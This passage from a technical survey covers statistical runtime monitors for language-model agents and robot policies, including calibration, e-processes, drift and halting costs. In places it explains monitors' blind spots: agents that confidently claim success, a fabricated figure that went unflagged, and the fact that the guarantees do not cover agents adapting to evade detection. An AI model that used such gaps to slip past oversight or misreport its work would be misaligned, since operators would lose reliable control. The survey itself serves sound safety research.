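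The raw threshold is easier to calibrate than E-valuator because it needs only healthy runs and can use all of them. E-valuator also needs failed runs and sets aside half of its data to train the classifiers. However, a single raw threshold does not account for how the normal score changes over a run.

The choice of score mattered more than the choice of calibrated rule. On Mistral-7B, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the process-reward model with the generating model's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, recall fell from over 90% to around 50%, and all four monitors lost substantial recall.

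The same method can guarantee recall instead. If the designer calibrates on failing runs and picks a threshold that at least 90% of them cross, the monitor misses at most 10% of future failures on average. The false-alarm rate then depends on the score, and in the MATH experiment it was high whenever the permitted share of misses was low. Schirmer and colleagues present this option as an advantage over E-valuator, but a designer could calibrate E-valuator's ratio on failing runs in the same way.

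### CURA: alarms for a desktop agent

CURA shows how the method works with a statistic that nobody could mistake for a likelihood ratio. Kumar and colleagues used it to monitor an agent that solved 290 of 361 desktop tasks and failed 71. At each step, it combines six measurements:

- how often the agent's reasoning over the last ten steps announced a change of approach or admitted that something wasn't working;
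- how unusual the step's duration, token count, reasoning length and effect on the screen were for that type of action;
- how much the next screenshot differed from the prediction of a simple model trained on successful runs;
- the number of tokens the agent produced;
- how evenly the agent's visits were spread over the different screens it had seen;
- how new the latest screens were, which counts against an alarm.

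At each step, CURA standardizes the six numbers, adds them with signs fixed in advance, subtracts 0.5, and feeds the result into a CUSUM. Learn-then-Test sets the threshold on successful runs held out from CURA's training, with δ = 5%. For α = 10%, the threshold was 16.97.

At this setting CURA caught 30 of the 71 failures (42.3%), with a false-alarm rate of 6.6%. Kumar and colleagues measured that rate on the same successful runs they had used to set the threshold, which tends to make it look lower than it would be on new runs. They therefore also split the successful runs at random into training, calibration and test sets, and did this 200 times. The next table gives CURA's averages on the test runs, along with the recall of two simpler alarms.

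| α | CURA's false-alarm rate | CURA's recall | Recall of a CUSUM on tokens alone | Recall of a fixed step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 24% | 27% | 18% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 41% | 34% | 34% |
| 20% | 14.0% | 56% | 38% | 47% |

The false-alarm rate on the test runs exceeded α in 2.0%, 4.5% and 6.5% of the splits, respectively, close to the 5% the guarantee permits.

The fixed step limit is a useful baseline because it ignores what the agent does. At α = 10% it flags every run that reaches step 40, which catches a third of the failures. CURA's advantage of seven percentage points is about five of the 71 failures. The table slightly favors the simpler alarms because their figures come from the calibration runs. Even so, there is only modest evidence that CURA's other signals add much information beyond the length of a run. When Kumar and colleagues ranked finished runs by risk, CURA's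 combined score separated failures from successes slightly better than the total token count did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Recall depended heavily on task type. CURA caught 61% of the failures on tasks that involved several applications, where the agent often struggled for a long time. It caught two of the nine browser failures and none of the five in the word processor and the media player. In most of the missed runs, the agent finished quickly, showed no repetition or other odd behaviour, and confidently claimed success.

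The measurements also don't suit every agent. Kumar and colleagues refitted a version of the combined score for a weaker open model, which mostly failed by looping until it ran out of steps. For that agent, adding the physiological measurements (duration, tokens and so on) didn't help, and adding the visual ones gave a worse ranking than length and token count alone.

#### The betting variant

Kumar and colleagues also tried an anytime-valid version that replaces CUSUM with a bet. Each step gets a conformal p-value based on how its score ranks among scores from healthy runs. A gambler bets that these p-values will be unusually small, and the threshold for the gambler's wealth is the usual 1/α.

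At α = 10%, this variant raised false alarms in 9.7% of successful runs, more than CUSUM did. It also caught fewer failures, but Kumar and colleagues give no recall figure, so how many fewer is unclear. Its only advantage in this experiment was that it raised the alarm earlier.

Its formal guarantee also may not hold, because the bet may not be fair at every step. A p-value that compares one step with a pool of healthy steps is fair on average over runs, but it may not be fair after several slow steps, because they make another slow step more likely. The observed 9.7% is just within the limit but doesn't prove that the bet is fair at every step. Calibration on the maximum of each run avoids this problem because it never compares single steps.

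### Robot policies and time-varying bands

Monitors for robot policies use the same calibration with other scores. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives a score for VLA policies that produce movements by flow matching. Such a policy turns random noise into an action chunk, a short sequence of planned movements, in about four to ten small steps. If the policy were certain what to do, every sample of noise would move in a straight line and at constant speed towards the same action. Bends in the path and changes of speed therefore indicate uncertainty.

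If $v_t$ is the velocity at step *t* of this process, the score over the first *p* steps is

$$\text{accel}_p=\frac{p\sum_{t=1}^{p-1}\lVert v_t-v_{t-1}\rVert}{\sum_{t=0}^{p-1}\lVert v_t\rVert}.$$

The numerator measures how much the velocity changes, and the denominator corrects for speed. The policy computes all these velocities anyway, so the score requires no extra calls to the policy. Other methods have the policy generate 16 or 32 alternative action chunks and measure how much they differ.

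The monitor runs a CUSUM on this score. It subtracts the average level in successful runs plus a quarter of a standard deviation, so that brief spikes don't add up to an alarm. In simulation, Rao and colleagues set the threshold from the highest CUSUM value in each of 50 successful runs, with α = 10%. Under the rank formula, the threshold is the 46th of the 50 sorted peaks.

In tests on eight combinations of policy and simulated benchmark and on one real two-armed robot, the monitor caught 69% of failures on average, with a range of 40% to 94%. The best competing method, which trains a small classifier on successes and failures, caught 64%. The competitors' results varied more between settings. One method that compares successive plans caught 90% of failures in one setting and 6% in another, where it had nothing to compare because the robot finished each plan before making a new one. In simulation,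 the monitor's median alarm came 18 to 34 action chunks before the failed run ended.

The best result, 94%, came from the real robot, but its false-alarm guarantee is weak. Rao and colleagues calibrated that monitor on eight successful runs, and a 10% guarantee requires at least nine. With eight, even a threshold at the highest peak guarantees only a false-alarm rate of at most 11.1%. The same runs also determined the average level and the standard deviation, so the statistics of past and new runs aren't strictly exchangeable. The main results table lists recall at the target rate of 10%, not the monitors' actual false-alarm rates.

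The monitor can't use this score to catch mistakes that a policy makes without hesitation. One policy, for example, turned on the wrong burner of a stove instead of turning off the right one. In other runs, the monitor raised an alarm when the robot dropped an object or paused to look for one, but the robot then recovered. These count as false alarms under the outcome null, although the monitor had detected a real disruption.

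#### Should the threshold change during a run?

Many robot monitors use a threshold that varies with the step. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents one such monitor, FIPER, which raises an alarm only when two scores are high together. One score measures how unfamiliar the robot's observations are, and the other measures how much the policy's alternative plans disagree. Both scores vary considerably during successful runs and are often lowest at the start. Römer and colleagues therefore compute the average score at each step over some of the successful runs, then use the rest to set a band above this average, wide enough that at most a chosen share of successful runs should ever leave it.

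This method also calibrates on run maxima. The designer subtracts the step's average from each score, divides by the normal spread at that step, and takes the highest result in each run. Requiring both scores to cross their thresholds can't produce more false alarms than using either score alone, because every joint alarm is also an alarm for each score.

Rao and colleagues object that such bands fail in long runs. A successful robot stops when it finishes the task, while a failing one usually continues until time runs out. Few successful runs last into the later time steps, and eventually none do. The usual remedy is to repeat each successful run's last score until all the runs are equally long. The late part of the band then rests on copied scores, while most of the failing runs are still in progress.

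The objection is sound for tasks whose successful runs vary greatly in length, but a constant threshold must be high enough for the noisiest phase of a healthy run, which makes it too high for the quiet phases. The normal level depended on the step in both Greenberg and Mannor's rewards and the spacecraft landings of *OOD-RL-Bench*. A reasonable compromise is to use a varying band while enough successful runs are still in progress and a constant threshold afterwards. A run that outlasts all successful examples is suspicious for that reason alone, as the fixed step limit in the CURA experiment shows.

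### Do runs that always end need an unlimited guarantee?

Sadhuka and colleagues argue that the 1/α rule is needlessly strict for most agents because it allows for a run that never ends. Real agents finish or reach a step limit. In a three-step version of the flag example with a threshold of 20, the exact likelihood ratio raises the alarm only if the checker flags all three steps, which happens in 0.1% of healthy runs and 6.4% of failing ones. Calibration on past runs would permit an alarm at any two flags, raising the false-alarm rate to 2.8% and the recall to 35%.

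The runs in the experiments were about that short. Runs on MedQA's medical questions averaged 2.4 steps, and the 1/α rule flagged only 4.5% of successful runs when α allowed 50%. HotpotQA runs averaged 4.7 steps, and the rule flagged 21% of the successful ones. The gap narrows further as runs get longer. In the 100-step flag example, lowering the threshold from 20 to 13 brings the alarm forward by only about one step.

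With a calibrated threshold, an operator can still stop a run at any time, as long as runs are no longer than the past ones. If the operator ends a run early for a reason other than an alarm, such as cost, the monitor has fewer chances to raise a false alarm, so the limit on false alarms still holds.

A threshold calibrated on whole past runs doesn't guarantee the same false-alarm rate if runs are allowed to continue longer. Suppose an operator calibrates a CUSUM on healthy 100-step runs of the flag example, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, and then doubles the step limit. CUSUM keeps resetting, so the second hundred steps produce about as many false alarms as the first, and the rate rises to nearly 10%. A likelihood ratio that starts at step 1 is much less sensitive to the longer limit. With the exact ratio and a threshold of 13, the rate stays below 7.7% however long the run lasts, by Ville's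 inequality.

For agents that may run without limit, Sadhuka and colleagues suggested the 1/α rule in their first version. But its guarantee requires the exact ratio, and the chess and Mistral-7B results showed that it can fail when the ratio is estimated. An unlimited guarantee is therefore most useful where the null hypothesis provides a fair bet without past runs, as it does for barrier certificates. For a language-model agent with a learned score, it is safer to set a step limit, calibrate on healthy runs that were allowed to reach it, and recalibrate whenever the limit is raised.

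## When the false-alarm guarantee no longer holds

The guarantees so far limit false alarms to a share α of healthy runs, provided those runs behave as the designer assumed. This assumption can become false after deployment, even if the monitor doesn't change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists common causes, such as new kinds of prompts, new users, changes in the documents a system searches, and updates to the model.

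### When healthy runs change

Kumar and colleagues tested CURA, their monitor for desktop agents, under such a change. They replaced the model that writes the agent's plan with a stronger one and left the monitor as it was. They report that the false-alarm rate tripled. It had been 6.6% at α = 10%, so it would now be about 20%. The score's ranking of runs worsened less, with the probability of ranking a failed run above a successful one falling from 0.83 to 0.72.

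The only reported runs with the stronger planner were on tasks the original agent had failed, and 23 of those runs succeeded. If the new false-alarm rate comes from these 23 runs, it is imprecise, and harder tasks may explain part of the increase.

Dubey's monitor did far worse. Dubey calibrated it on healthy runs of the language model Qwen2.5 7B, then used it on Llama 3.1 8B with matching tasks, tools and injected faults. It flagged 75% of healthy runs, and its ranking of runs scored 0.53, close to chance. Recalibrating on Llama's own healthy runs raised the ranking score to 0.89, but that score doesn't measure how close the new threshold's false-alarm rate came to its 5% target.

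CURA mainly needed a new threshold, while Dubey's monitor needed a new model of normal behaviour. Fitting that model takes 1.7 seconds, so most of the work is collecting healthy runs under the exact conditions of use, including the same tools and sampling temperature, which controls how random the agent's output is. A new agent version can't have a 5% false-alarm guarantee until at least 19 successful runs have been collected. Changes in how runs fail can reduce recall, but they don't affect the guarantee because the threshold depends only on successful runs.

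Recalibration doesn't always fix the false-alarm rate. At a high temperature, Dubey's monitor still flagged 36% of healthy runs, even with a baseline from runs at the same temperature. Dubey attributes this to the temperature, but a threshold calibrated on exchangeable runs should hold at any temperature. Having too few healthy runs may be a better explanation, since Dubey's method can build a baseline from as few as 15.

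Checks without a threshold transferred more easily. Dubey's program, which recalculates an agent's totals and confirms its tool calls, caught all 110 failed Llama runs without any adjustment. It flagged none of the 10 healthy runs, but 10 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 20%.

### Calibrating on deliberately altered runs

If the designer can foresee a change, the calibration runs can include it. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried this with VLA policies in *SAFECAST*. They started with SAFE, which predicts failure from a policy's internal activations and uses a threshold that varies with the step. They added runs with distracting objects or reworded instructions when training the predictor and when setting the threshold. They then tested the modified method under other changes, including new objects, different lighting and altered starting positions.

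The table gives two measures, both averaged over 30 random seeds. The area under the curve measures how well the alarms separate failed runs from successful ones as α varies. It covers only the part of the curve that the thresholds reached, so a value of 0.5 doesn't mean the alarms did no better than chance. F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, and is averaged here over values of α from 10% to 90%.

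| Policy | Area, SAFE | Area, SAFECAST | F1, SAFE | F1, SAFECAST | F1 if every run is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, real robot | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in every setting, although the gain in area for OpenVLA was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On the real robot with π0, flagging every run would have given a higher F1 than either method because more than half of the runs failed. Adding more variety, such as new lighting and textures, generally made the results worse.

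These averages don't show whether the false-alarm rate stayed below α, and Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee. Even if new runs came from the same mixture as the calibration runs, the guarantee would cover only the average false-alarm rate across the mixture. If half the runs are ordinary and never raise a false alarm, an average rate of 5% still allows false alarms in 10% of the altered runs.

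### What replaces calibration runs

Some e-processes need no calibration runs because their null hypothesis describes healthy behaviour directly, but their guarantees also fail if healthy behaviour doesn't fit that description. In the flag example, the checker must flag at most 10% of healthy steps on average, whatever has happened so far in the run. For the barrier-certificate monitors, the certificate's condition must hold on the healthy system.

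Suppose a new set of tasks raises the healthy flag rate from 10% to 15%. The one-sided monitor with a threshold of 20 then raises a false alarm in about 14% of healthy runs, up from just under 3%. Each bet on a healthy run now has an average payoff of 1.17 instead of 1, so the gambler profits on average.

A limit that the operator chooses can't become outdated in this way. If the operator wants to halt any agent that is flagged on more than 10% of steps, the null hypothesis is a standard for the agent to meet. A run with a 15% rate violates that standard, so an alarm is correct even if the task would have succeeded.

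A null hypothesis can also be too precise. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) considers monitors that test whether the environment matches a model used to prove an agent safe. A single model learned from data is almost certainly slightly wrong, so the designer learns little from an alarm. The remedy is to test against a set of plausible models. A larger set makes the null hypothesis more likely to be true of healthy runs, but it also causes the monitor to miss more failures.

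### Testing whether the calibration still holds

An operator can also monitor the calibration, treating each completed run as one observation. If a threshold should flag 5% of successful runs, a gambler can bet that the rate has risen to 15%. When the true rate is 15%, the gambler's wealth reaches 20 after about 43 successful runs, ignoring overshoot. At 75%, the rate in Dubey's transfer test, four runs are enough. However, the operator can't learn whether a halted run would have succeeded, so they have to let at least a random sample of flagged runs continue.

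Conformal test martingales use more of the data. Like CURA's betting variant, they bet on p-values that rank each new score among past ones. If the data are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the bets have no expected gain. The test detects any change in the scores, even a harmless one.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, adapt the test to ignore some harmless changes. Their method has four steps:

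1. One martingale monitors only the inputs, such as the patients a medical model sees. A second monitors the model's prediction errors.
2. When the inputs change, a classifier learns to tell old inputs from new ones. From its output, WATCH estimates how much more common each kind of input has become.
3. WATCH weights the calibration scores accordingly. If one kind of input is now twice as common, its old scores count double in the ranking.
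4. If the second martingale still grows past its threshold, WATCH raises the alarm.

The null hypothesis is now that the relation between inputs and correct answers is unchanged and that the weights are right. If only the second martingale has grown, the relation has probably changed. If both have grown, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting to correct.

In a test on medical spending data, the researchers changed the mix of people after the first 500 of 3,000 observations. The model's 90% prediction intervals remained reliable, but the ordinary martingale raised an unnecessary alarm, while the weighted one did not.

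The researchers also introduced harmful changes and compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk monitor, which tracks the error rate directly. Both had a false-alarm limit of 1%. The table gives the average number of observations before each method raised an alarm.

| Dataset | WATCH | Unweighted martingale | Tracking the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 |
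| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

The weights reduce needless alarms. They don't speed up detection, since the unweighted martingale was just as fast. Both martingales were three to five times as fast as tracking the error rate, partly because they can react to any change in the errors, including one that keeps the rate within its limit.

Prinster and colleagues tested neural networks on tabular and image data and did not test agents. If each observation were a whole agent run, a delay of 116 observations would mean 116 runs. The method also needs the correct answer for each observation, and a poor estimate of the weights can itself cause an alarm.

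The general theory assumes that a new observation can depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. An agent that learns from its earlier runs might well violate this assumption. Early versions of the paper omitted it, and the researchers added it after finding a counterexample with three observations. They say the correction doesn't affect their experiments.

The monitor in *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) uses an e-process to test a related assumption, that a model's predicted probabilities still match what happens. On a standard simulated benchmark, the monitor detected changes about as often as the best competing methods, but took much longer when the change affected only some of the inputs.

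The source of the scores can also change, for example when a provider updates the language model that judges an agent's work. *Who Drifted* (2026) tracks the judge's scores on a set of anchor items to distinguish this from a change in the system being judged. An e-process on these scores raised a false alarm in 3% of streams without a change and detected 83% to 100% of real changes, depending on the dataset and the kind of change. A rolling z-test, which compares recent scores with earlier ones and does not correct for repeated checks, raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of the unchanged streams on the two datasets.

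### A correct guarantee about the wrong hypothesis

Even when the false-alarm guarantee holds exactly, halting a run after an alarm may not prevent any harm. A certificate monitor, for example, can raise a correct alarm in a run that never leaves the safe region.

The same problem affects any monitor that tests for normal behaviour when the operator cares about success. Suppose 90% of successful runs look normal, and the monitor flags 5% of them. The other 10% are unusual but harmless, and the monitor flags 80% of those. Its false-alarm rate among all successful runs is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80% = 12.5%, although the 5% guarantee for normal behaviour still holds. The operator can correct this by setting the threshold using all successful runs, including the unusual ones.

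The opposite error is missing a failing run because every score looks normal. In the document-editing task with the mistaken plan, the agent's result would have scored 0.29 out of 1. When the researchers supplied the right content, the same agent scored 0.99. CURA's measurements couldn't distinguish the two runs. In one of Dubey's examples, the agent made up a figure and the CUSUM stayed flat. Catching these failures requires a different check, such as comparing the plan or the answer with its sources.

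A bound on false alarms also does not guarantee that the monitor will detect an agent that adapts to it, because the bound applies only to healthy runs. Kumar and colleagues measured recall on agents that were not trying to avoid detection, and they make no claim about evasive agents.

### The error budget for 10,000 runs

At α = 0.05, a monitor may halt up to 500 of 10,000 healthy runs on average. That average holds whether or not the runs are independent, but the actual number of halts can vary much more if the runs share a cause of error. If an unlucky set of 99 calibration runs gives an operator a threshold with a true false-alarm rate above 9%, the monitor would halt more than 900 of the 10,000.

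The strictest way to reduce this number is to divide the 5% among all the runs, so that the chance of even one false halt is at most 5%. Each run then gets α = 0.000005. An e-process needs a threshold of 200,000, and in the flag example it detects a run that fails from the start after about 39 steps instead of 10. Calibrating a threshold from past runs would take nearly 200,000 healthy runs, which is unrealistic for most learned scores.

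Few operators need that much protection. If ten false halts in 10,000 healthy runs are acceptable, α can be 0.1%. The threshold is then 1,000, and the alarm comes after about 22 steps. Calibrating on past runs requires at least 999 healthy runs.

If the number of runs has no limit, the operator can give each new run a smaller share of the total false-alarm budget, just as a monitor can divide its budget across its checks within a run. Later runs then get less and less protection against failure. With shares proportional to one over the square of the run's number, the alarm in run 10,000 would come after about 70 steps.

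### Several monitors on one run

Running several monitors on the same agent also raises the false-alarm rate. Five monitors with α = 5% each can together flag up to 25% of healthy runs, or about 23% if they are independent. The Bonferroni correction gives each monitor α = 1%, which raises an e-process's threshold from 20 to 100.

A better method is to average the five e-processes and raise the alarm when the average reaches 20. The average of several e-values is an e-value, however strongly they depend on each other, because each has an expected value of at most 1, and so does their average. If any one of the five reaches 100, the average is at least 20, so averaging never raises the alarm later than the Bonferroni correction does. Averaging can raise the alarm earlier when there is some evidence from several monitors. When only one monitor responds to the failure, averaging takes about five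 steps longer in the flag example than using that monitor alone.

The guarantee holds at every step only if each bet is fair given everything that all five monitors have seen. Otherwise, a stopping rule could use one monitor's scores to pick a moment when another's wealth is high by chance.

Vovk and Wang prove in *E-values* (2019) that no symmetric way of combining e-values gives stronger evidence than averaging them, unless it assumes something about how they depend on each other. The operator can weight the average unequally to favour a more reliable monitor, if the weights are chosen in advance.

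Averaging can't combine weak evidence into strong evidence. If five monitors each have an e-value of 15, the average is 15 and there is no alarm. If the monitors were independent, the operator could multiply their e-values and get about 760,000. But monitors that read the same run are rarely independent, so multiplying would usually overstate the evidence.

### Limiting the share of false halts

An operator may want to limit the share of halts that are mistakes, rather than how many healthy runs are halted. The average of that share, counted as zero when there are no halts, is the false discovery rate (FDR). *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) presents e-BH, a method for limiting the FDR that is named after the older Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for p-values.

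For *K* runs, e-BH sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest number *k* for which

$$\frac{k\,e_{[k]}}{K}\ \ge\ \frac1\alpha ,$$

where $e_{[k]}$ is the *k*-th largest e-value. It then halts the runs with the *k* largest e-values. If it halts *R* runs, each of them has an e-value of at least *K*/(α*R*).

Each healthy run that e-BH halts adds 1/*R* to the share of false halts. Its e-value *e* is at least *K*/(α*R*), so 1/*R* is at most α*e*/*K*. The expected e-value of a healthy run is at most 1, so each healthy run adds at most α/*K* to the FDR. There are at most *K* healthy runs, so the FDR is at most α.

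The proof for e-BH makes no assumption about how the runs depend on each other. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs either a particular kind of positive dependence or a stricter level (nearly ten times stricter for 10,000 tests). In *ERCIM News*, Lindon gives the lack of a dependence assumption as a reason to use e-BH for software releases at companies such as Netflix. Engineers first try a new version on a small random group of devices and may monitor hundreds of related measurements at once.

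The argument also holds when the operator halts runs at different times, provided that *K* is fixed, each halted run keeps the e-value it had when it stopped, and the bets are fair given the scores of all the runs. An endless stream of new runs requires online FDR control methods instead.

Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 runs in the flag example fail from the start and e-BH halts about 900 runs. With α = 5%, each halted run needs an e-value of at least about 222, and at most about 45 of those halts should be mistakes. A monitor with a run-level false-alarm rate of 5% could halt 450 of the 9,000 healthy runs.

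In runs with a 40% flag rate, the higher threshold delays the alarm from about step 10 to step 17, but nearly all of these runs still trigger an alarm before step 100. Milder failures are missed more often: with a 20% flag rate and a bet designed for it, recall over 100 steps falls from just under 80% to just under 50%. If only one of the 10,000 runs fails, its e-value must reach 200,000 to trigger an alarm, the same as if the operator had divided the budget over all the runs.

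*Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that the actual FDR of e-BH is often far below α, so the procedure misses more failures than it needs to. If the distribution of e-values in healthy runs is known, the operator can multiply the e-values by a correction factor without exceeding the FDR limit. Wang and Ramdas say that factors between 1.3 and 10 are common in simple examples.

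E-BH is a poor match for monitors that only report whether a run crossed a calibrated threshold. At α = 5%, an alarm is equivalent to an e-value of 20, and no alarm to an e-value of 0. With the FDR limit also at 5%, e-BH would halt runs only if all *K* runs had raised an alarm. Ranking each run among past runs gives finer evidence, but a small calibration set limits its strength. One standard formula converts a p-value *p* into the e-value $1/\sqrt p-1$. With 99 healthy calibration runs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, which gives an e-value of only 9. At a 5% FDR limit, e-BH never halts a run with an e-value below 20.

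The FDR guarantee also depends on the null hypothesis describing healthy runs accurately. If the expected e-value of a healthy run is 1 + ε instead of 1, the limit on the FDR rises from α to α(1 + ε). A small ε barely changes the limit, but in a betting process the error can compound at every step. If healthy runs are flagged at a rate of 15% instead of the assumed 10%, the expected wealth reaches 4.7 after ten steps, which raises a 5% limit to about 23%.

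## Detection delay, the cost of a halt and the choice of error rate

A stricter limit on false alarms usually delays the alarm, so the choice of α also affects how long failures continue. The table compares the main methods on the flag example, each set for a false-alarm rate of about 5% over 100 steps. Delays are counted from the step where the failure begins. They are averages that ignore overshoot, except for the Bonferroni figures, which show how long the monitor takes to catch half of the failing runs.

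| Method | What it assumes | What it guarantees | Delay, failure from step 1 | Delay, failure after 50 healthy steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni correction | A valid test at each step and a known step limit | At most 5% false alarms up to the limit | 18 | About 35 |
| Two-sided SPRT | Known flag rates that stay the same all run | Roughly 5% false alarms and 10% misses | 8 | Usually missed, because the test has already cleared the run |
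| Likelihood-ratio e-process from step 1 | A healthy flag rate of at most 10%, whatever came before | At most 5% false alarms in a run of any length | 10 | 46 |
| E-process with half its stake on step 1 and half spread over 100 steps | The same | The same | 12 | 27 |
| Confidence sequence from a mixture over all failing rates | Independent steps with a constant healthy rate | All intervals contain the true rate with probability 95% | 14 | 34 |
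| CUSUM, *h* = 7.6 | A healthy flag rate of at most 10%, whatever came before | At most 5% false alarms over 100 steps | 24 | 24 |
| CUSUM calibrated on past runs, *h* ≈ 5.2 | New runs exchangeable with at least 19 healthy past runs | 5% false alarms on average, in runs no longer than the past ones | 16 | 16 |

The e-process from step 1 and CUSUM with *h* = 7.6 use the same bets. CUSUM allows for 100 possible starting steps, which raises the evidence required for a halt by ln 100 = 4.6 nats and adds about 15 steps to the delay. The e-process avoids this added delay but loses evidence during healthy steps. If failures may start at any time and there are no past runs to calibrate on, splitting the stake is a good default.

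### Evidence needed and evidence per step

The delays of the likelihood-ratio methods follow from one rule:

$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{\text{evidence needed}+\text{evidence lost before the failure}}{\text{average evidence per failing step}} .$$

Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025) prove in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* that no test can do much better. They consider independent scores from a single distribution and tests that eventually catch every failing run. If such a test flags at most a share α of healthy runs, its average delay is at least ln(1/α) divided by the divergence between the failing distribution and the closest healthy one. In the flag example, that is 3.0/0.311, or 9.6 steps. Lorden's bound for late failures has the same form, with the average run length in place of 1/α.

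A better score can reduce the delay below this limit because it increases the denominator, the information each failing step provides. Suppose an improved checker flags 60% of failing steps instead of 40%, and still flags 10% of healthy ones. Each failing step then provides 0.751 nats instead of 0.311. The e-process needs about 4 steps to detect a failure that starts at step 1, which no test on the old score could achieve at α = 5%, and CUSUM's delay falls from 24 steps to 10. In the hallucination-onset study, most of the gain in speed also came from a better score.

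The next table shows how the delay grows as α falls.

| Method and onset | α = 5% | α = 1% | α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-process, failure from step 1 | 10 | 15 | 22 |
| E-process, failure after 50 healthy steps | 46 | 51 | 59 |
| CUSUM, either onset | 24 | 30 | 37 |

Making α 50 times smaller adds ln 50 = 3.9 nats to the evidence required for an alarm, which takes about 13 more steps in every row. In a 100-step run, that delay is modest if the failure starts at step 1, but for a late failure it pushes the e-process's average alarm past the end of the run. With the improved checker, the same change would add only about five steps.

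The rule assumes that evidence arrives at a steady rate, but in real failures it seldom does. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, had three language models read failed conversations and agent runs in full and rate how relevant each turn was to the failure. Across five datasets, the models rated only 5% to 11% of turns as highly relevant, and the first such turn came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through. The models could see how each run ended, so a monitor might detect trouble earlier or later than these ratings suggest. But if most steps of a failing run look healthy, the delay is mainly the wait for the first informative step, which no choice of test or α can shorten.

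### Counting the failures that a monitor misses

Averaging detection delay over caught failures only, as Schirmer and colleagues do, makes a monitor that misses the difficult cases look better than it is. Suppose one monitor catches 20% of failures, on average a tenth of the way through the run, and another catches 80%, on average four tenths of the way through. The first monitor's average delay is a quarter of the second's, although it lets 80% of failures run to the end. Baidya and colleagues also average over flagged runs only, but they check recall separately.

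Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, propose a measure that includes missed failures. The penalized detection time of a failed run is the fraction of the run that has passed at the alarm, or 1 if there is no alarm. In the example, it averages 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.82 for the first monitor and 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52 for the second, which is clearly better because its average is lower. The measure counts from the start of the run, so nobody has to mark the step where the failure began. This suits robots that drop an object and try again, but it also counts healthy steps before a late failure as detection delay.

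A monitor that always fires at step 0 would get a perfect score of 0, so Seligmann and colleagues plot the measure against precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and report the area under the curve, where lower is better. On simulated tasks with the robot policy X-VLA, a detector that compares successive plans separated failed from successful runs almost perfectly, but its area was 0.31. VLA-FAIL was slightly less accurate but raised alarms earlier, and its area was 0.18.

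### When halting a run pays

An operator can't decide from recall or delay whether to act on an alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes two ways to choose a threshold. The first maximizes recall within a false-alarm budget. The second assigns a value to each correct alarm and a loss to each false one, then maximizes value minus loss. Operators can use the second to judge which false-alarm budgets make sense.

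Let *p* be the share of runs that fail, *R* the recall, *S* the average saving from halting a failing run, *f* the false-alarm rate and *L* the average loss from halting a healthy run. Halting pays if

$$p\,R\,S>(1-p)\,f\,L,\qquad\text{or}\qquad f<\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{R\,S}{L}.$$

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of failures and saves 60 steps each time, while each false halt leads to 100 steps of repeated work. If 20% of an agent's runs fail, the monitor saves steps overall as long as its false-alarm rate is below 13.5%. If only 5% fail, the rate must be below 2.8%. At α = 5%, the same monitor would therefore reduce the total number of steps for an agent that fails 20% of the time but increase it for one that fails 5% of the time.

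The cost of running the monitor reduces what halting saves. For coding agents, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) derive in *StopLoss* that halting lowers the cost per solved task only if the share of execution cost it avoids exceeds the monitoring cost, as a share of the same total, plus the share of successes lost. They trained a small language model to predict failure from an agent's last three actions and their results, and compared it with large general-purpose models that judged the same excerpts.

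On 425 tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the agent's runs cost $28.44 in total. The small monitor added $0.44 in checks and lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5%. Checks by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the large judges, cost $33.20, more than the runs themselves. With another agent on the same tasks, Claude Opus 5 ranked failures better than any other judge in the study. It avoided 16.0% of the execution cost, but its checks added 44.9%, so the cost per solved task rose by 34.7%.

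Cost per solved task can fall even when a monitor halts many runs that would have succeeded. On the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, where successful runs were longer, the small monitor's threshold halted 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded, or 27.8% against a target of 5%. It also halted 30 failing runs. The cost per solved task fell by 24.2%, but only 104 tasks were solved. That may be acceptable to someone with an endless supply of interchangeable tasks, but not to someone who needs each of these tasks done.

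Calibration data also cost money, and *Doomed from the Start* counts this cost. The number of runs needed to recover it is the cost of the data divided by the net saving per run. Collecting the 999 healthy runs needed for α = 0.1% takes about 2,000 attempts if half of them succeed. A monitor that saves a net 10% of the cost of an average run would recover the cost of those attempts after about 20,000 runs. Most of this cost disappears if the operator has already logged enough runs.

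When a halted run can be restarted with little loss, a large α can be the right choice. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), a monitor for coding agents with a 25% false-alarm budget caught 68.3% of failing runs and saved 49.0% of all tokens, which could then be used for new attempts.

An alarm may also trigger a correction instead of a halt, and the loss is then a success that the correction spoils. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, show that corrections raise the success rate only if

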